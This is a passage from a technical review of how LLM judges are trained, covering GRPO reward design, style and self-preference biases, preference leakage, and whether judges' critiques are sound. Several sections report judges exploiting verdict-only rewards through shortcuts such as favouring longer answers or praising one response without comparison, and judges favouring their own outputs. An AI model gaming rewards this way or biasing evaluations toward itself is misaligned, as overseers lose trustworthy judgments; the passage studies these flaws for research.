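Raychev and colleagues added a consistency bonus when they trained their story judges, but later worked out that it had no effect. A correct judgment earned 1, plus another 1 if the majority verdict was correct in both orders. In the earlier group with three correct verdicts and one wrong one, the bonus changes the rewards from 1, 0, 1 and 1 to 2, 0, 2 and 2. GRPO's normalization cancels this doubling, just as it cancelled J1's penalty for wrong verdicts.

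In general, let aᵢ be 1 for a correct judgment and 0 for a wrong one, with group mean ā and standard deviation s. If a bonus turns every reward in the group into c × aᵢ, with the same positive c, then

(c aᵢ − c ā) / (c s) = (aᵢ − ā) / s

The factor c cancels out, except for a negligible difference from the tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator. This requires that wrong judgments earn 0, all correct judgments in the group get the same factor, and the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. Versions of GRPO that skip the division would keep the bonus, which would give extra weight to pairs that the judge already gets right in both orders.

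J1's consistency reward doesn't meet these conditions, because it withholds the reward from some correct judgments instead of raising it for all of them. The J1 paper reports five judgments per prompt but doesn't specify how to match judgments in one answer order with those in the other. There are two natural ways to match them.

If the program pairs individual judgments, two correct judgments in the same group can earn different rewards, since one may have a correct partner and the other a wrong one. Suppose the evaluator is right 90% of the time when the better answer comes first and 30% when it comes second. In large groups, GRPO with the plain reward weights the gradients for these orders by 3.3 and 2.2. Pairing changes the weight for each order to q / √(pq(1 − pq)), where p is the chance of a correct verdict in that order and q is the chance in the other. The weights become 0.7 for the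 easy order and 2.0 for the hard one, so training concentrates on the order in which the evaluator does badly.

If the program instead sets one factor for a whole group, that factor is either 1, which changes nothing, or 0, which makes all rewards equal, so the group provides no training signal. The reward then works as a filter on the training pairs. Either way, it differs from a plain reward for correct verdicts. An 8-point fall in flips on 12,000 pairs is far too large to be sampling noise.

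### Style and the right differences

J1's gains on RM-Bench were much larger than FARE's, but its starting models made more errors. An evaluator that always chose the more elaborate answer would score about 50%, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.0% before training.

Both papers report only the overall score, which mixes resistance to style with the ability to spot errors. That score still implies a minimum for hard accuracy, which is accuracy on the third of comparisons where the good answer is plainer than the bad one. FARE-20B scores 90.5% overall, so it must get at least 71.5% of these right, even if it is perfect on the rest. The same calculation gives at least 69.7% for gpt-oss-20B before any judge training, so FARE-20B largely inherited its resistance to style. For J1-70B the minimum is only 48.1%, too low to show much about its resistance to style.

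In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a judge directly not to be swayed by style. The judge first lists the differences between two answers and labels each one material or immaterial. In the two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, the use of "entanglement" instead of "superposition" would be material and the extra length immaterial. The judge then turns the material differences into criteria, applies them to both answers and gives its verdict.

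Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on 50,000 examples from a much larger Qwen model. When generating the criteria, this teacher model received a list of differences between the answers but not the answers themselves, which made it harder to produce criteria that suited an answer it already favoured. The fine-tuned judge is then trained with GRPO on 5,000 pairs that it judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts.

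The GRPO reward is the product of two scores. The first is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. The second measures how well the judge's stated differences and criteria match the teacher's verified list. Each claim can match only one item, so a vague claim can't get credit for several. The number of claims that count is also capped, so the judge can't keep raising its score by adding more.

"Spurious correctness" is the share of correct verdicts reached without matching evidence. These are the results for the 8B judge:

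| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5% |
| Then GRPO on verdicts alone | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6% |
| Then GRPO with the two parts added | 85.1 | 74.0 | 10.2% |
| Then GRPO with the two parts multiplied | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1% |

Rewarding the judge only for its verdicts raised its score on the easier benchmark, lowered its score on the one designed to expose style bias, and nearly doubled spurious correctness. Chen and colleagues argue that the judge learned shortcuts. If the longer answer is better in, say, 60% of training pairs, an unsure judge will be right more often by picking the longer answer than by guessing at random, and the reward reinforces that habit.

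The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than the explanation suggests. The drop on RM-Bench is 1.7 points, smaller than the 2.6-point difference between two nearly identical J1 runs on the same benchmark. Spurious correctness changed much more, but the full method has an advantage on this measure because it trains on the kind of match the measure counts. RightDiff's high score also doesn't establish that it resists style bias better than FARE. Chen and colleagues measured 70.5% for FARE-8B on RM-Bench, below RightDiff's 76.1%, but the FARE paper reports 79.2%.

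### Does either method have the advantage?

Neither rejection sampling nor reinforcement learning has been shown to reduce bias more than the other. The best evaluators trained with each method are about equally consistent when the answer order changes. FARE-8B, trained with rejection sampling, averages 82.3% consistency over five benchmarks. J4R, trained with reinforcement learning, reaches 81.1% and 80.5% on two of them, using a tiny fraction of the data but a reward scheme designed to reduce order bias.

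The comparisons on equal data conflict. In the J4R experiments, GRPO clearly beat distillation and DPO, but both of those used critiques from another model, whereas FARE learns from its own. In the J1 experiments, EvalPlanner, which uses DPO, had a flip rate of 25.7% on PPE, against 36.8% for GRPO with the plain reward. With the consistency reward, the two methods are close. J1's reported flip rate is three points higher than EvalPlanner's, but the accuracies in each order imply that EvalPlanner is right in exactly one order on 30.8% of pairs and J1 on 28.8%. Unreadable verdicts may account for the discrepancy.

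Reinforcement learning makes it easy to reward an evaluator for consistency when the answer order changes. Rejection sampling could also select for consistency by keeping a judgment only when the evaluator is also right with the answers swapped, though FARE's filter has no such rule.

No experiment has compared how the two methods affect length and style bias by training the same model on the same pairs with each. There is little reason to expect rejection sampling to avoid these biases, because a filter that checks only the verdict would keep judgments that rely on the same shortcuts a verdict-only reward reinforces. The largest measured reductions came from OffsetBias, which changed the training pairs, and RightDiff, which changed which reasons are rewarded.

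## Do evaluators favour their own outputs, and does training change that?

Some models favour their own outputs when they act as judges, though by much less than early studies suggested, and some recent models mark their own outputs down. Experiments on related questions suggest that fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken the bias. Nobody appears to have measured the bias in FARE or J1 before and after training.

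### What counts as self-preference

A judge is right to pick its own answer when that answer is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines self-preference as the extra probability that a judge votes for its own inferior answer, compared with a similarly inferior answer from another model.

Suppose a judge compares its own answers to 100 questions with a rival's. Its own answer is better on 60 questions and the rival's is better on 40. The judge picks its own answer on 52 of those 60 questions and 14 of those 40, 66 times in total. When the judge's answers to those 40 questions are replaced with a third model's, which are also worse than the rival's, the judge picks the third model's answer 12 times.

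| Measure | Calculation | Apparent bias |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for itself, compared with an even split | 66% − 50% | 16 points |
| Votes for itself, compared with true quality | 66% − 60% | 6 points |
| Votes for its own inferior answers, compared with another model's | 14/40 − 12/40 | 5 points, on the 40 lost questions |

Twelve of the 14 mistaken votes would have happened whoever had written the answer, so only two of them count as self-preference.

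A trained evaluator normally writes verdicts rather than answers, so its "own" outputs are in practice those of its starting model and close relatives. FARE-20B, for example, might favour answers from gpt-oss-20B and rank that model too high. When an evaluator supplies rewards for reinforcement learning, the effect depends on which outputs it favours. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a bonus applied equally to everything a generator wrote would cancel out, but a bonus for the outputs closest to the evaluator's own style would still affect training.

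### Recognition and preference

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng linked self-preference to self-recognition in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They had models compare news summaries and found that the models could pick out their own, with stronger recognition going with stronger preference. They then used fine-tuning to change how well the models recognised their own text. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this intensified both recognition and preference. It was an early sign that training can make self-preference worse.

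Early studies had no good way of separating bias from quality, since a strong model should often prefer its own work. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, tackled this with the DBG score, the difference between a biased judge and a "gold" one:

DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

Here δ is the quality gap between the judge's answer and its rival's, b is the judge's bias towards its own answer, and σ is the logistic function. With b = 0.4, the score is about 10 points when the two answers are equally good (δ = 0). When the judge's answer is clearly better (δ = 2), the same bias adds fewer than 4 points.

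Chen and colleagues measure self-preference as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate that three reference models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3) give the same answers. The reference models' combined verdict matched people's on 74 of 100 pairs. Using them as a baseline can reverse a conclusion about bias. By this measure, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct slightly underrated its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, giving them a 52.3% win rate when the reference models gave them 54.5%. Llama gave Qwen's answers only 50.0%, so comparing the two judges alone would have suggested that Qwen favoured its own answers.

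The DBG score also rises when a judge is merely careless. Suppose a judge has no self-preference but gets a share e of its comparisons wrong, whoever wrote the better answer. If its own answer is better on a share a of the questions, its score is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e − a = e(1 − 2a)

This value is positive whenever the judge's own answers are usually worse. A judge that chooses at random (e = 0.5) and writes the better answer 8% of the time scores 42 points. The small Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 41.7 against the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Chen and colleagues conclude that small models have more self-preference than large ones, but this model's score may only reflect random choices.

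### Substituting another model's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues designed their check to remove the effect of careless judging:

1. Take the questions on which the judge's answer is worse than a rival's, according to an answer key or reference judges.
2. Measure the probability that the judge votes for its own answer, averaged over both orders.
3. Replace that answer with one from another model that also lost to the same rival on the same question, and measure the probability again. If several models qualify, average over them.
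4. Subtract the second probability from the first, and test whether the average difference is above zero.

They applied this to reproductions of four earlier studies, with 16 models and nine datasets. On average, the substitution removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

The 89.6% is a mean of percentage reductions, some of which exceed 100% because the difference turned negative. The underlying vote shares are easier to interpret. Across the paper's 50 combinations of judge and dataset that don't involve news summaries, judges gave their own inferior answers an average of 39% of the vote, only 4.8 points more than they gave other models' inferior answers.

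Roytburg and colleagues attribute the rest to uncertainty, because a model that can't solve a problem often can't recognise the right solution either. Their evidence is that judges were about as undecided over another model's losing answers as over their own. But a judge that confidently shared another model's mistake would also vote for both answers. The substitution shows that authorship matters little, but not that uncertainty explains the rest.

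The method also reverses the trend across model sizes. The table shows Qwen2.5 models judging their own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests. The DBG scores cover all questions, while the other columns cover only the questions on which the judge's own answer lost.

| Judge | DBG score | Vote for its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
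|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 41.7 | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | – | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | 35.8% | +3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.1 | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.6 | 22.3% | +11.9 |

The smallest model split its votes almost evenly regardless of who wrote the losing answer, as it would if it were guessing. The larger models made fewer mistakes, but authorship accounted for more of them.

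### How much bias remains

The largest remaining differences include 23.3 points for Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 22.9 points for Gemma-2-9B on AlpacaEval. The difference for Qwen2.5-72B is about 20 points on both MMLU and a set of maths problems, though the maths figure is based on only 20 questions.

Some of this difference may still reflect answer quality, because the method matches answers by whether they lost, not by how badly. A strong model's losing answers are often near misses, so a good judge should prefer them to a weaker model's losing answers. Roytburg and colleagues partly tested this on maths, code and MMLU by using only the two models closest to the judge in accuracy. The difference fell from 11.6 points to 3.9 (standard error 3.9) for Qwen2.5-32B, and from 12.8 to 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B.

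Another of their checks, however, gives good evidence that some self-preference is real. When they used only substitutes that had reached the same wrong final answer as the judge, the differences were 11.8 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 13.5 for Llama-3.3-70B. Those judges apparently preferred their own arguments for the same wrong answer.

On news summaries, which the original 2024 study also used, GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less often than for other models' inferior summaries. The other summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and may have been better, so this is only weak evidence that GPT-4 is biased against itself. It still makes the early results look less secure.

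Most trained evaluators write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Among five judges tested on three datasets, doing so lowered the difference in 11 of 15 cases, including all five on MMLU. On maths problems, however, it raised the difference from 9.4 to 18.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from −2.8 to 18.4 for Qwen2.5-14B.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 newer models and found that eight significantly favoured their own answers, while nine significantly favoured other models' answers. They used pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated as almost equally good. They counted how often each judge chose its own answer in both orders, then subtracted a baseline measured on pairs written by other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74.1% of the time against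 a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19.3% of the time against 42.2%.

Subtracting the baseline probably doesn't remove a judge's general preferences, such as one for long answers, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Either answer in an outside pair can serve as the target, so the baseline comes to about half the judge's rate of consistent verdicts, whatever its preferences. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would still seem to favour itself. The quality matching is also rough, because the study counts answers as equal if their mean ratings are within 0.25 points, while the two raters differed by 0.54 points on average.

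### What fine-tuning has done to judges

The evidence on training mostly concerns general chat models. Chen and colleagues found that, in one comparison, the base model Llama-3.1-8B had a DBG score of 25.6 points, while the version Meta trained to follow instructions scored 0.2. Post-training therefore doesn't necessarily add self-preference. However, the base model's answers were generally worse, so careless judging could account for part of its high score.

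Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 conversations. The DBG scores fell from 10.5 to 2.1 for Llama and from 2.1 to 1.1 for Qwen. Meta's and Alibaba's own instruction-tuned versions, trained on different data, scored 6.1 and 7.6. The shared data may have aligned the two models' preferences, as Chen and colleagues suggest. It would also have made their answers more alike, giving each judge less reason to prefer its own. If the two models also became evenly matched, the contribution of careless judging to the scores would have shrunk towards zero.

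Style seems to be part of the reason evaluators favour their own outputs. The base Llama-3.1-8B's score against a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 18.7 to 7.2 when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same "attractive" style.

Barzdukas and colleagues come closest to testing whether judge training reduces self-preference. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compare its own summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's, and used three other models to supply the reference verdicts. They then tried a prompt warning the judge about self-preference, DPO on the reference verdicts, and activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations while it runs. They derived the vector from the difference between the activations for biased and unbiased verdicts.

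| Method | Mistaken votes for itself that changed | Correct votes for itself that changed | Correct votes for the other model that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Steering, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Steering, authors shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |

The warning prompt changed none of the mistaken votes. Barzdukas and colleagues emphasise that steering corrected 97% of them, but the vector mostly made the judge vote against its own outputs. If 40 of 100 votes for its own outputs were mistaken, steering with authorship hidden would correct about 39 of them and spoil 52 of the 60 correct ones. DPO training would correct about 20 and spoil 7, so it was much better at distinguishing deserved from undeserved votes.

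Unreliable labels weaken even this result. Human checkers agreed with only 43.8% of the reference verdicts in the "mistaken" group, so by human standards the judge was often right to prefer its own summary. The DPO training also used all three groups of examples, and the paper describes no separate test set.

Prompting may help when it changes the task and doesn't just warn the model. Yang and colleagues had the most biased models judge which answer was better on each of five criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, and took the majority verdict. This reduced their bias scores by 31.5% on average.

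### Preference leakage

A judge may also favour models that learned from it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase for the inflated scores a student model receives when its judge is related to the model that wrote its training data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer 30,000 prompts, fine-tuned copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, and used the three original models to judge the students.

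The leakage score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the two judges' average for that student, as a percentage of that average. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%, the average is 50%. GPT-4o's figure is 10 points above the average, or 20% of it. Gemini favours its own student by the same amount, so the score is 20%.

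For students based on Mistral-7B, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Students based on Qwen-2.5-14B showed the same pattern. Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread, but every large score involves Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may judge outputs similarly, in which case each would favour the other's students as much as its own.

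The effect weakens as the relationship becomes more distant.

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data writer fine-tuned on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5) | 2.8% |

The judges favoured their students even though they could identify those students' answers only about as well as by guessing, although a small classifier trained for the task could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. This suggests that recognition is not the only cause of the favouritism, and surface features matter more. For GPT-4o and Gemini, rewriting the answers to remove their style lowered the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting lowered it to 9.8%.

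The score also depended on how the student was trained. Fine-tuning on the related model's answers gave 23.6%, while DPO on that model's preferences between answers gave 5.2%. The student was the model being judged, so these figures don't show that DPO makes a judge fairer.

### What each way of training an evaluator could do

No experiment compares how distillation, rejection sampling and reinforcement learning affect an evaluator's self-preference, so the predictions below are inferences from how the methods work.

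Distillation could lead an evaluator to favour its teacher's outputs instead of its own. SFR-Judge-8B, for instance, learned from the judgments of Llama-3.1-70B and might favour answers in that model's style. Li and colleagues' definition of leakage includes judges trained on a related model's outputs, but their inheritance experiment covers only the reverse case, in which the model that generated the data had learned from the judge.

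Although rejection sampling trains the evaluator on its own critiques, the filter should weaken its preference for its own answers, just as it weakens a preference for answers in one position. This requires that the training pairs include the evaluator's own answers and that the labels are fair.

In their warning prompt, Barzdukas and colleagues link self-preference to low perplexity, meaning that a judge prefers text it finds easy to predict. Rejection sampling trains an evaluator on its own critiques, which makes its writing even easier for it to predict. If this explanation is right, rejection sampling could strengthen the evaluator's preference for its own style, even while the filter makes its verdicts fairer.

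Reinforcement learning rewards an evaluator for agreeing with the labels, so its effect on self-preference depends on where the labels come from. With labels from an answer key, training penalises self-preference whenever it causes a mistake. If another model supplies the labels, training rewards the evaluator for copying that model's preferences, including any preference for that model's own outputs. The story judges and the Meta and Yale judges described earlier both learned from a single model's labels.

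For all three methods, it matters which models wrote the training answers. If one model wrote both answers in a pair, as in the *Self-Taught Evaluators* recipe behind most of J1's data, authorship can't predict the label, so training neither rewards nor penalises self-preference. FARE's data includes answers from 12 generators, some much stronger than others. If its pairs mix generators, the stronger models' answers will be correct more often, and an evaluator that can't tell which answer is correct could gain accuracy by favouring the stronger models' style. It would then favour gpt-oss-20B's answers only to the extent that they share that style. The data could therefore matter more than the choice between rejection sampling and reinforcement learning.

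### A before-and-after test

The benchmarks Salesforce and Meta report for FARE and J1 do not measure self-preference. On JudgeBench, self-preference can hardly arise because GPT-4o wrote both answers in every pair.

Vu and colleagues report a partial result for another trained evaluator, FLAMe. On the bias benchmark CoBBLEr, its preference for its own outputs scored between 0.38 and 0.41, compared with 0.78 for GPT-4 and 0.25 for random choice. Again, there is no score from before judge training. The test also reuses responses from an earlier study of other models, so it is unclear what counts as the output of a model built only to evaluate.

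*FinGrAct* (2025), a paper on automatic fact-checking, had Prometheus rate 203 explanations written by its own underlying model. Prometheus overrated 26% of them by at least two points compared with human ratings, and underrated 5%. Without its ratings of other models' explanations for comparison, this could be general leniency rather than a preference for its own model's outputs.

Roytburg and colleagues have already tested both of J1's starting models. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the excess vote for its own inferior answers was −4.7 points on maths problems, 0.3 on MMLU, 1.0 on code and 6.8 on AlpacaEval. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, it was −3.8 on maths, 23.3 on MMLU and 9.0 on code. Testing whether training changed this bias would require running J1 on the same pairs. J1 and its starting models should use the same prompt, because the published figures come from verdicts without reasoning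 and J1 reasons first.

For FARE-20B, a researcher would collect questions that gpt-oss-20B answers wrongly and a rival answers correctly, along with wrong answers from other models of similar ability. The untrained model and the trained evaluator would then judge identical pairs in both orders. If s is the probability of voting for the wrong answer, the effect of training is

[s_trained(own) − s_trained(other)] − [s_start(own) − s_start(other)]

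where "own" means gpt-oss-20B's answer in both cases. If the difference between own and other varied from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.4, a thousand questions would give each bracket a standard error of about 1.3 points. That would be enough to detect a change of five points.

To compare training methods, a researcher would train copies of one starting model on the same data by distillation, rejection sampling and GRPO. The test should include answers from the teacher and from any model that supplied labels, since a trained evaluator may now favour those models' answers over its own. It should also include open-ended requests with human labels, because Li and colleagues found the least leakage on questions with a definite answer.

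## Are the evaluator's written reasons sound, and does it need them?

Even when strong models reach the correct verdict, about a quarter to a third of their critiques are flawed, and training on verdicts alone can make critiques worse. Whether an evaluator needs a critique depends on the model. Without a critique, FARE-8B judges more accurately, while FARE-20B becomes much less accurate on most tests.

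### Right verdicts for false reasons

In an example from *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Response A correctly gets 6.62 hours. Response B divides by 3,600 instead of multiplying when converting the speed of light to metres per hour, and gets about five minutes. Qwen3-8B judged this pair several times. In one judgment, it picked A because B's conversion was wrong. In another, it also picked A, but called B's five minutes "factually correct" and preferred A for using the usual rounded value of the speed of light.

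The second judgment would earn J1's full reward and pass FARE's filter, because both check only the verdict.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often models give a correct verdict with a flawed critique. They used comparisons from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which human annotators explain their choices, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro check each model's critique against the human one. The critique was flawed in 26% of correct verdicts for Gemini itself, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. On maths problems, where guessing rarely works, models almost never reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

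These rates may be too high, because a critique counts as flawed if it misses the annotator's main points, even when it makes a different, valid point. The measure is fairly reliable, though. Versions of it agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% to 94% of the time on 49 hand-labelled critiques.

### Judging with and without a critique

Xu and colleagues tested both FARE models with a prompt that asks only for the verdict. For FARE-20B, they also removed the private reasoning.

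| Benchmark | FARE-8B, with critique | FARE-8B, verdict only | FARE-20B, with critique | FARE-20B, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 55.7 | 60.0 | 64.3 | 62.0 |
| ReasoningJudgeBench | 51.1 | 52.6 | 57.1 | 55.2 |
| PPE correctness | 63.8 | 64.9 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| RM-Bench | 79.2 | 81.8 | 90.5 | 85.5 |
| When2Call | 80.3 | 86.6 | 76.7 | 89.1 |
| ProcessBench | 63.5 | 63.7 | 84.4 | 73.3 |

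FARE-8B does at least as well without a critique as with one on all six benchmarks. Without a critique, FARE-20B does worse on five of them but much better on When2Call, the tool-use test.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the original training of gpt-oss-20B, the model FARE-20B started from, made it rely on reasoning before it answers. FARE-8B started from a base model without that training. Practice at direct judgment can't explain the difference, since 60% of FARE-20B's training judgments had no critique, compared with 40% of FARE-8B's. The test also removed FARE-20B's private reasoning along with its visible critique, so its losses may come mostly from the missing reasoning and be weak evidence of the critique's value.

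The ProcessBench results support this explanation. To find the first wrong step in a long solution, a model has to check the steps one by one, which is hard to do without writing anything. FARE-20B loses 11 points when it can't write anything first, while FARE-8B loses none, which suggests that FARE-8B's critiques included little checking.

Other experiments mostly favour reasoning. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared small Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, and found that reasoning added about 10 points on RewardBench while using less than twice the computation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on three benchmarks in *Reasoning Is Not Free*. The gains were largest in maths and code, while judgments about safety and factual knowledge improved little and sometimes got worse. In some failures, the reasoning had introduced irrelevant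 considerations.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that most general-purpose models became less consistent when the explanation was removed from their prompts, though DeepSeek-V3 stayed about as consistent or improved on hard pairs. FARE-8B may differ from most of these models because it was trained on direct judgments.

### What this means for speed

A direct verdict takes a few tokens, while J1's reasoning takes about 500. The evaluator still has to read the question and the responses, but it generates almost no text. Direct verdicts make FARE-8B faster without reducing its accuracy, and the only loss is the written reasoning that a person could check.

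Whether FARE-20B should write a critique depends on the use. Xu and colleagues also had it pick the best of ten answers, with and without a critique, for each of four generators on six sets of maths and coding problems. Averaged over the 24 combinations, its picks were correct 0.3 points more often without a critique. This is surprising, because omitting the critique lowered its score on PPE correctness by 5.5 points. Picking from ten answers may be more forgiving, because several are often correct and the evaluator needs to find only one.

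Zhang and colleagues train a router that turns the judge's reasoning on or off for each comparison, aiming for the highest accuracy within a limit on average compute. A router tuned on one mix of questions might use too much compute on another, so training gives extra weight to the comparisons the router gets wrong and to those that use the most compute.

### What J1 writes before its verdict

Whitehouse and colleagues found that J1's critiques come to follow a pattern. The evaluator lists criteria for the question, writes its own reference answer, compares the responses with it and re-checks whether they are correct. The version that scores one response at a time writes less, usually 300 to 400 tokens, because it has no second response to compare.

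The J1 paper concludes that J1 judges better because it learned steps such as setting criteria and writing a reference answer. However, J1's prompt already asks for criteria and, where helpful, a reference answer, so reinforcement learning didn't have to discover them. The paper also has no test that removes one element at a time, so the contribution of the reference answer is unknown.

Xu and colleagues chose not to have FARE write its own reference answers. They argue that a wrong reference can do severe damage, and that producing an answer is harder than judging one. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) supports the first point. Judges that answered the question themselves and used that answer as a guide became more accurate on questions they had answered correctly and less accurate on the others.

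Whether a reference helps therefore depends on how often the judge can solve the problem. Suppose it raises accuracy from 80% to 90% on questions the judge can solve and lowers it from 60% to 45% on the rest. The judge must then solve more than 60% of the questions for the reference to help overall. The worst case is when the judge makes the same mistake as one of the responses, because its reference will seem to confirm the wrong answer whichever response is shown first.

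### Majority votes

On PPE correctness, a majority vote over 32 judgments raises J1-8B's score by 2.7 points and J1-70B's by 0.8. The gains vary by subject, and J1-8B gains most on maths, where it goes from 70.0% to 76.6%. FARE's largest gain is 3.3 points, for the 20B model on MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge and reasoning questions.

Voting lowered some scores. On the programming problems in PPE, FARE-8B fell from 55.7% to 54.9% and FARE-20B from 59.3% to 57.3%. J1-70B fell from 67.3% to 67.2% on instruction following. Each subject has only about 2,500 pairs, so the smaller changes are within sampling error.

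Voting makes a judge's most common verdict more likely to be the final one, whether or not it is right. If each judgment of a pair is right with probability 0.6, a majority of 32 is right about 87% of the time, but this falls to about 13% if the probability is 0.4. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on half the coding pairs and 30% of the time on the other half. A single judgment is then right on 60% of pairs, but the majority vote is right on only about 50%. Voting therefore reduces random errors but increases those caused by a systematic misunderstanding.

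They are also expensive. At about 500 tokens each, 32 judgments come to 16,000 tokens per verdict, a high price for J1-70B's 0.8 points.

### Rewarding reasons that people also gave

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, tried to train the judge's reasons as well as its verdict. GPT-5 splits the annotators' explanations in HelpSteer3 into separate points. The judge lists its own reasons, and another model matches each one to at most one human point, as in RightDiff. "Rationale consistency" is the share of the human points that the judge also made.

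In one case, a user wanted adverts of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked the better set. o3's explanation cited the other set's overlong adverts and its failure to name the product, matching three of the four points that humans made. o3-mini's explanation cited the winner's emoji as a strength, along with its heading, which claimed that the adverts were under 100 characters. It matched none of the human points.

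The training method is GRPO, with a reward equal to the verdict score (1 or 0) multiplied by a score for the reasons. The reasons are scored by average precision, which is higher when the ones that match the annotator's come first. If the annotator made four points and the judge's first and third reasons match, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/4 ≈ 0.42. If the first two match instead, it is (1/1 + 2/2)/4 = 0.5. A wrong verdict gets a reward of 0, however good the reasons. This matters because when Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded a judge for its reasons alone, its verdicts began to contradict its reasons.

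They compared this reward with one for correct verdicts only, using the same data and training pipeline.

| Starting model | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict × reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict × reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

The JudgeBench gains are substantial, at 32 and 22 pairs. The scores aren't comparable with FARE's, apparently because this paper uses a more lenient scoring rule. For example, GRAM-R² gets 81.0% in this paper but 43.7% in Sun and colleagues' test, which uses consistent accuracy.

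Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 25.1% to 21.1% on HelpSteer3 and from 23.9% to 16.8% on creative writing. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Wang, Liu and colleagues think the judge stopped checking carefully because easier cues earned almost the same reward. With the combined reward, one-sided praise nearly disappeared and consistency rose to 37.2% on HelpSteer3. On creative writing it reached only 25.3%, barely above the starting model, so the improvement carried over only weakly to a new subject.

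Better reasons may account for only part of the higher accuracy. The judge also learns from more of its data, because the combined reward, like RightDiff's, can give critiques different scores even when all the sampled verdicts for an item are correct.

This approach needs human critiques, which most datasets lack. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a second model to predict how well a critique would match a human one, and used its predictions where no human critique existed. A correct verdict earns a reward of 1, plus a bonus for a good critique. They kept updating the second model during training because it became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed. They report an average of 64.8% for the 7-billion-parameter judge, against 61.6% without the bonus, but the seven scores behind the 64.8% figure actually average 63.4%. The bonus therefore adds about 1.9 points, and each training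 step takes 26% longer.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a reward of 1 if its verdict is correct and a second model accepts its reasoning, and 0 otherwise.

### Decision Certificate Supervision

Sun and colleagues point out that a critique can differ from a human explanation and still be valid, or resemble one and contain false claims. Their method, Decision Certificate Supervision (DeCert), needs no human explanations. It treats the critique as an argument for the verdict and scores it from 0 to 1 on three checks.

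- **Soundness:** whether the claims are true and follow from one another. A conclusion scores no higher than its weakest premise.
- **Coverage:** whether the critique deals with the issues that matter. GPT-4o-mini lists up to six of these from the question and the responses, without seeing any judgment.
- **Decision support:** whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict.

The decision-support score weights each criterion and counts any criterion the critique leaves unsettled as favouring the other response. For general questions, the weights are 0.30 each for correctness and instruction following, 0.25 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. If a critique establishes only that A is better on the first two, A's margin is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, and the score is (1 + 0.20)/2 = 0.60.

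The overall score is the geometric mean of the three, so a very low score on one check can't be offset by the others. The two judgments about the speed of light score as follows:

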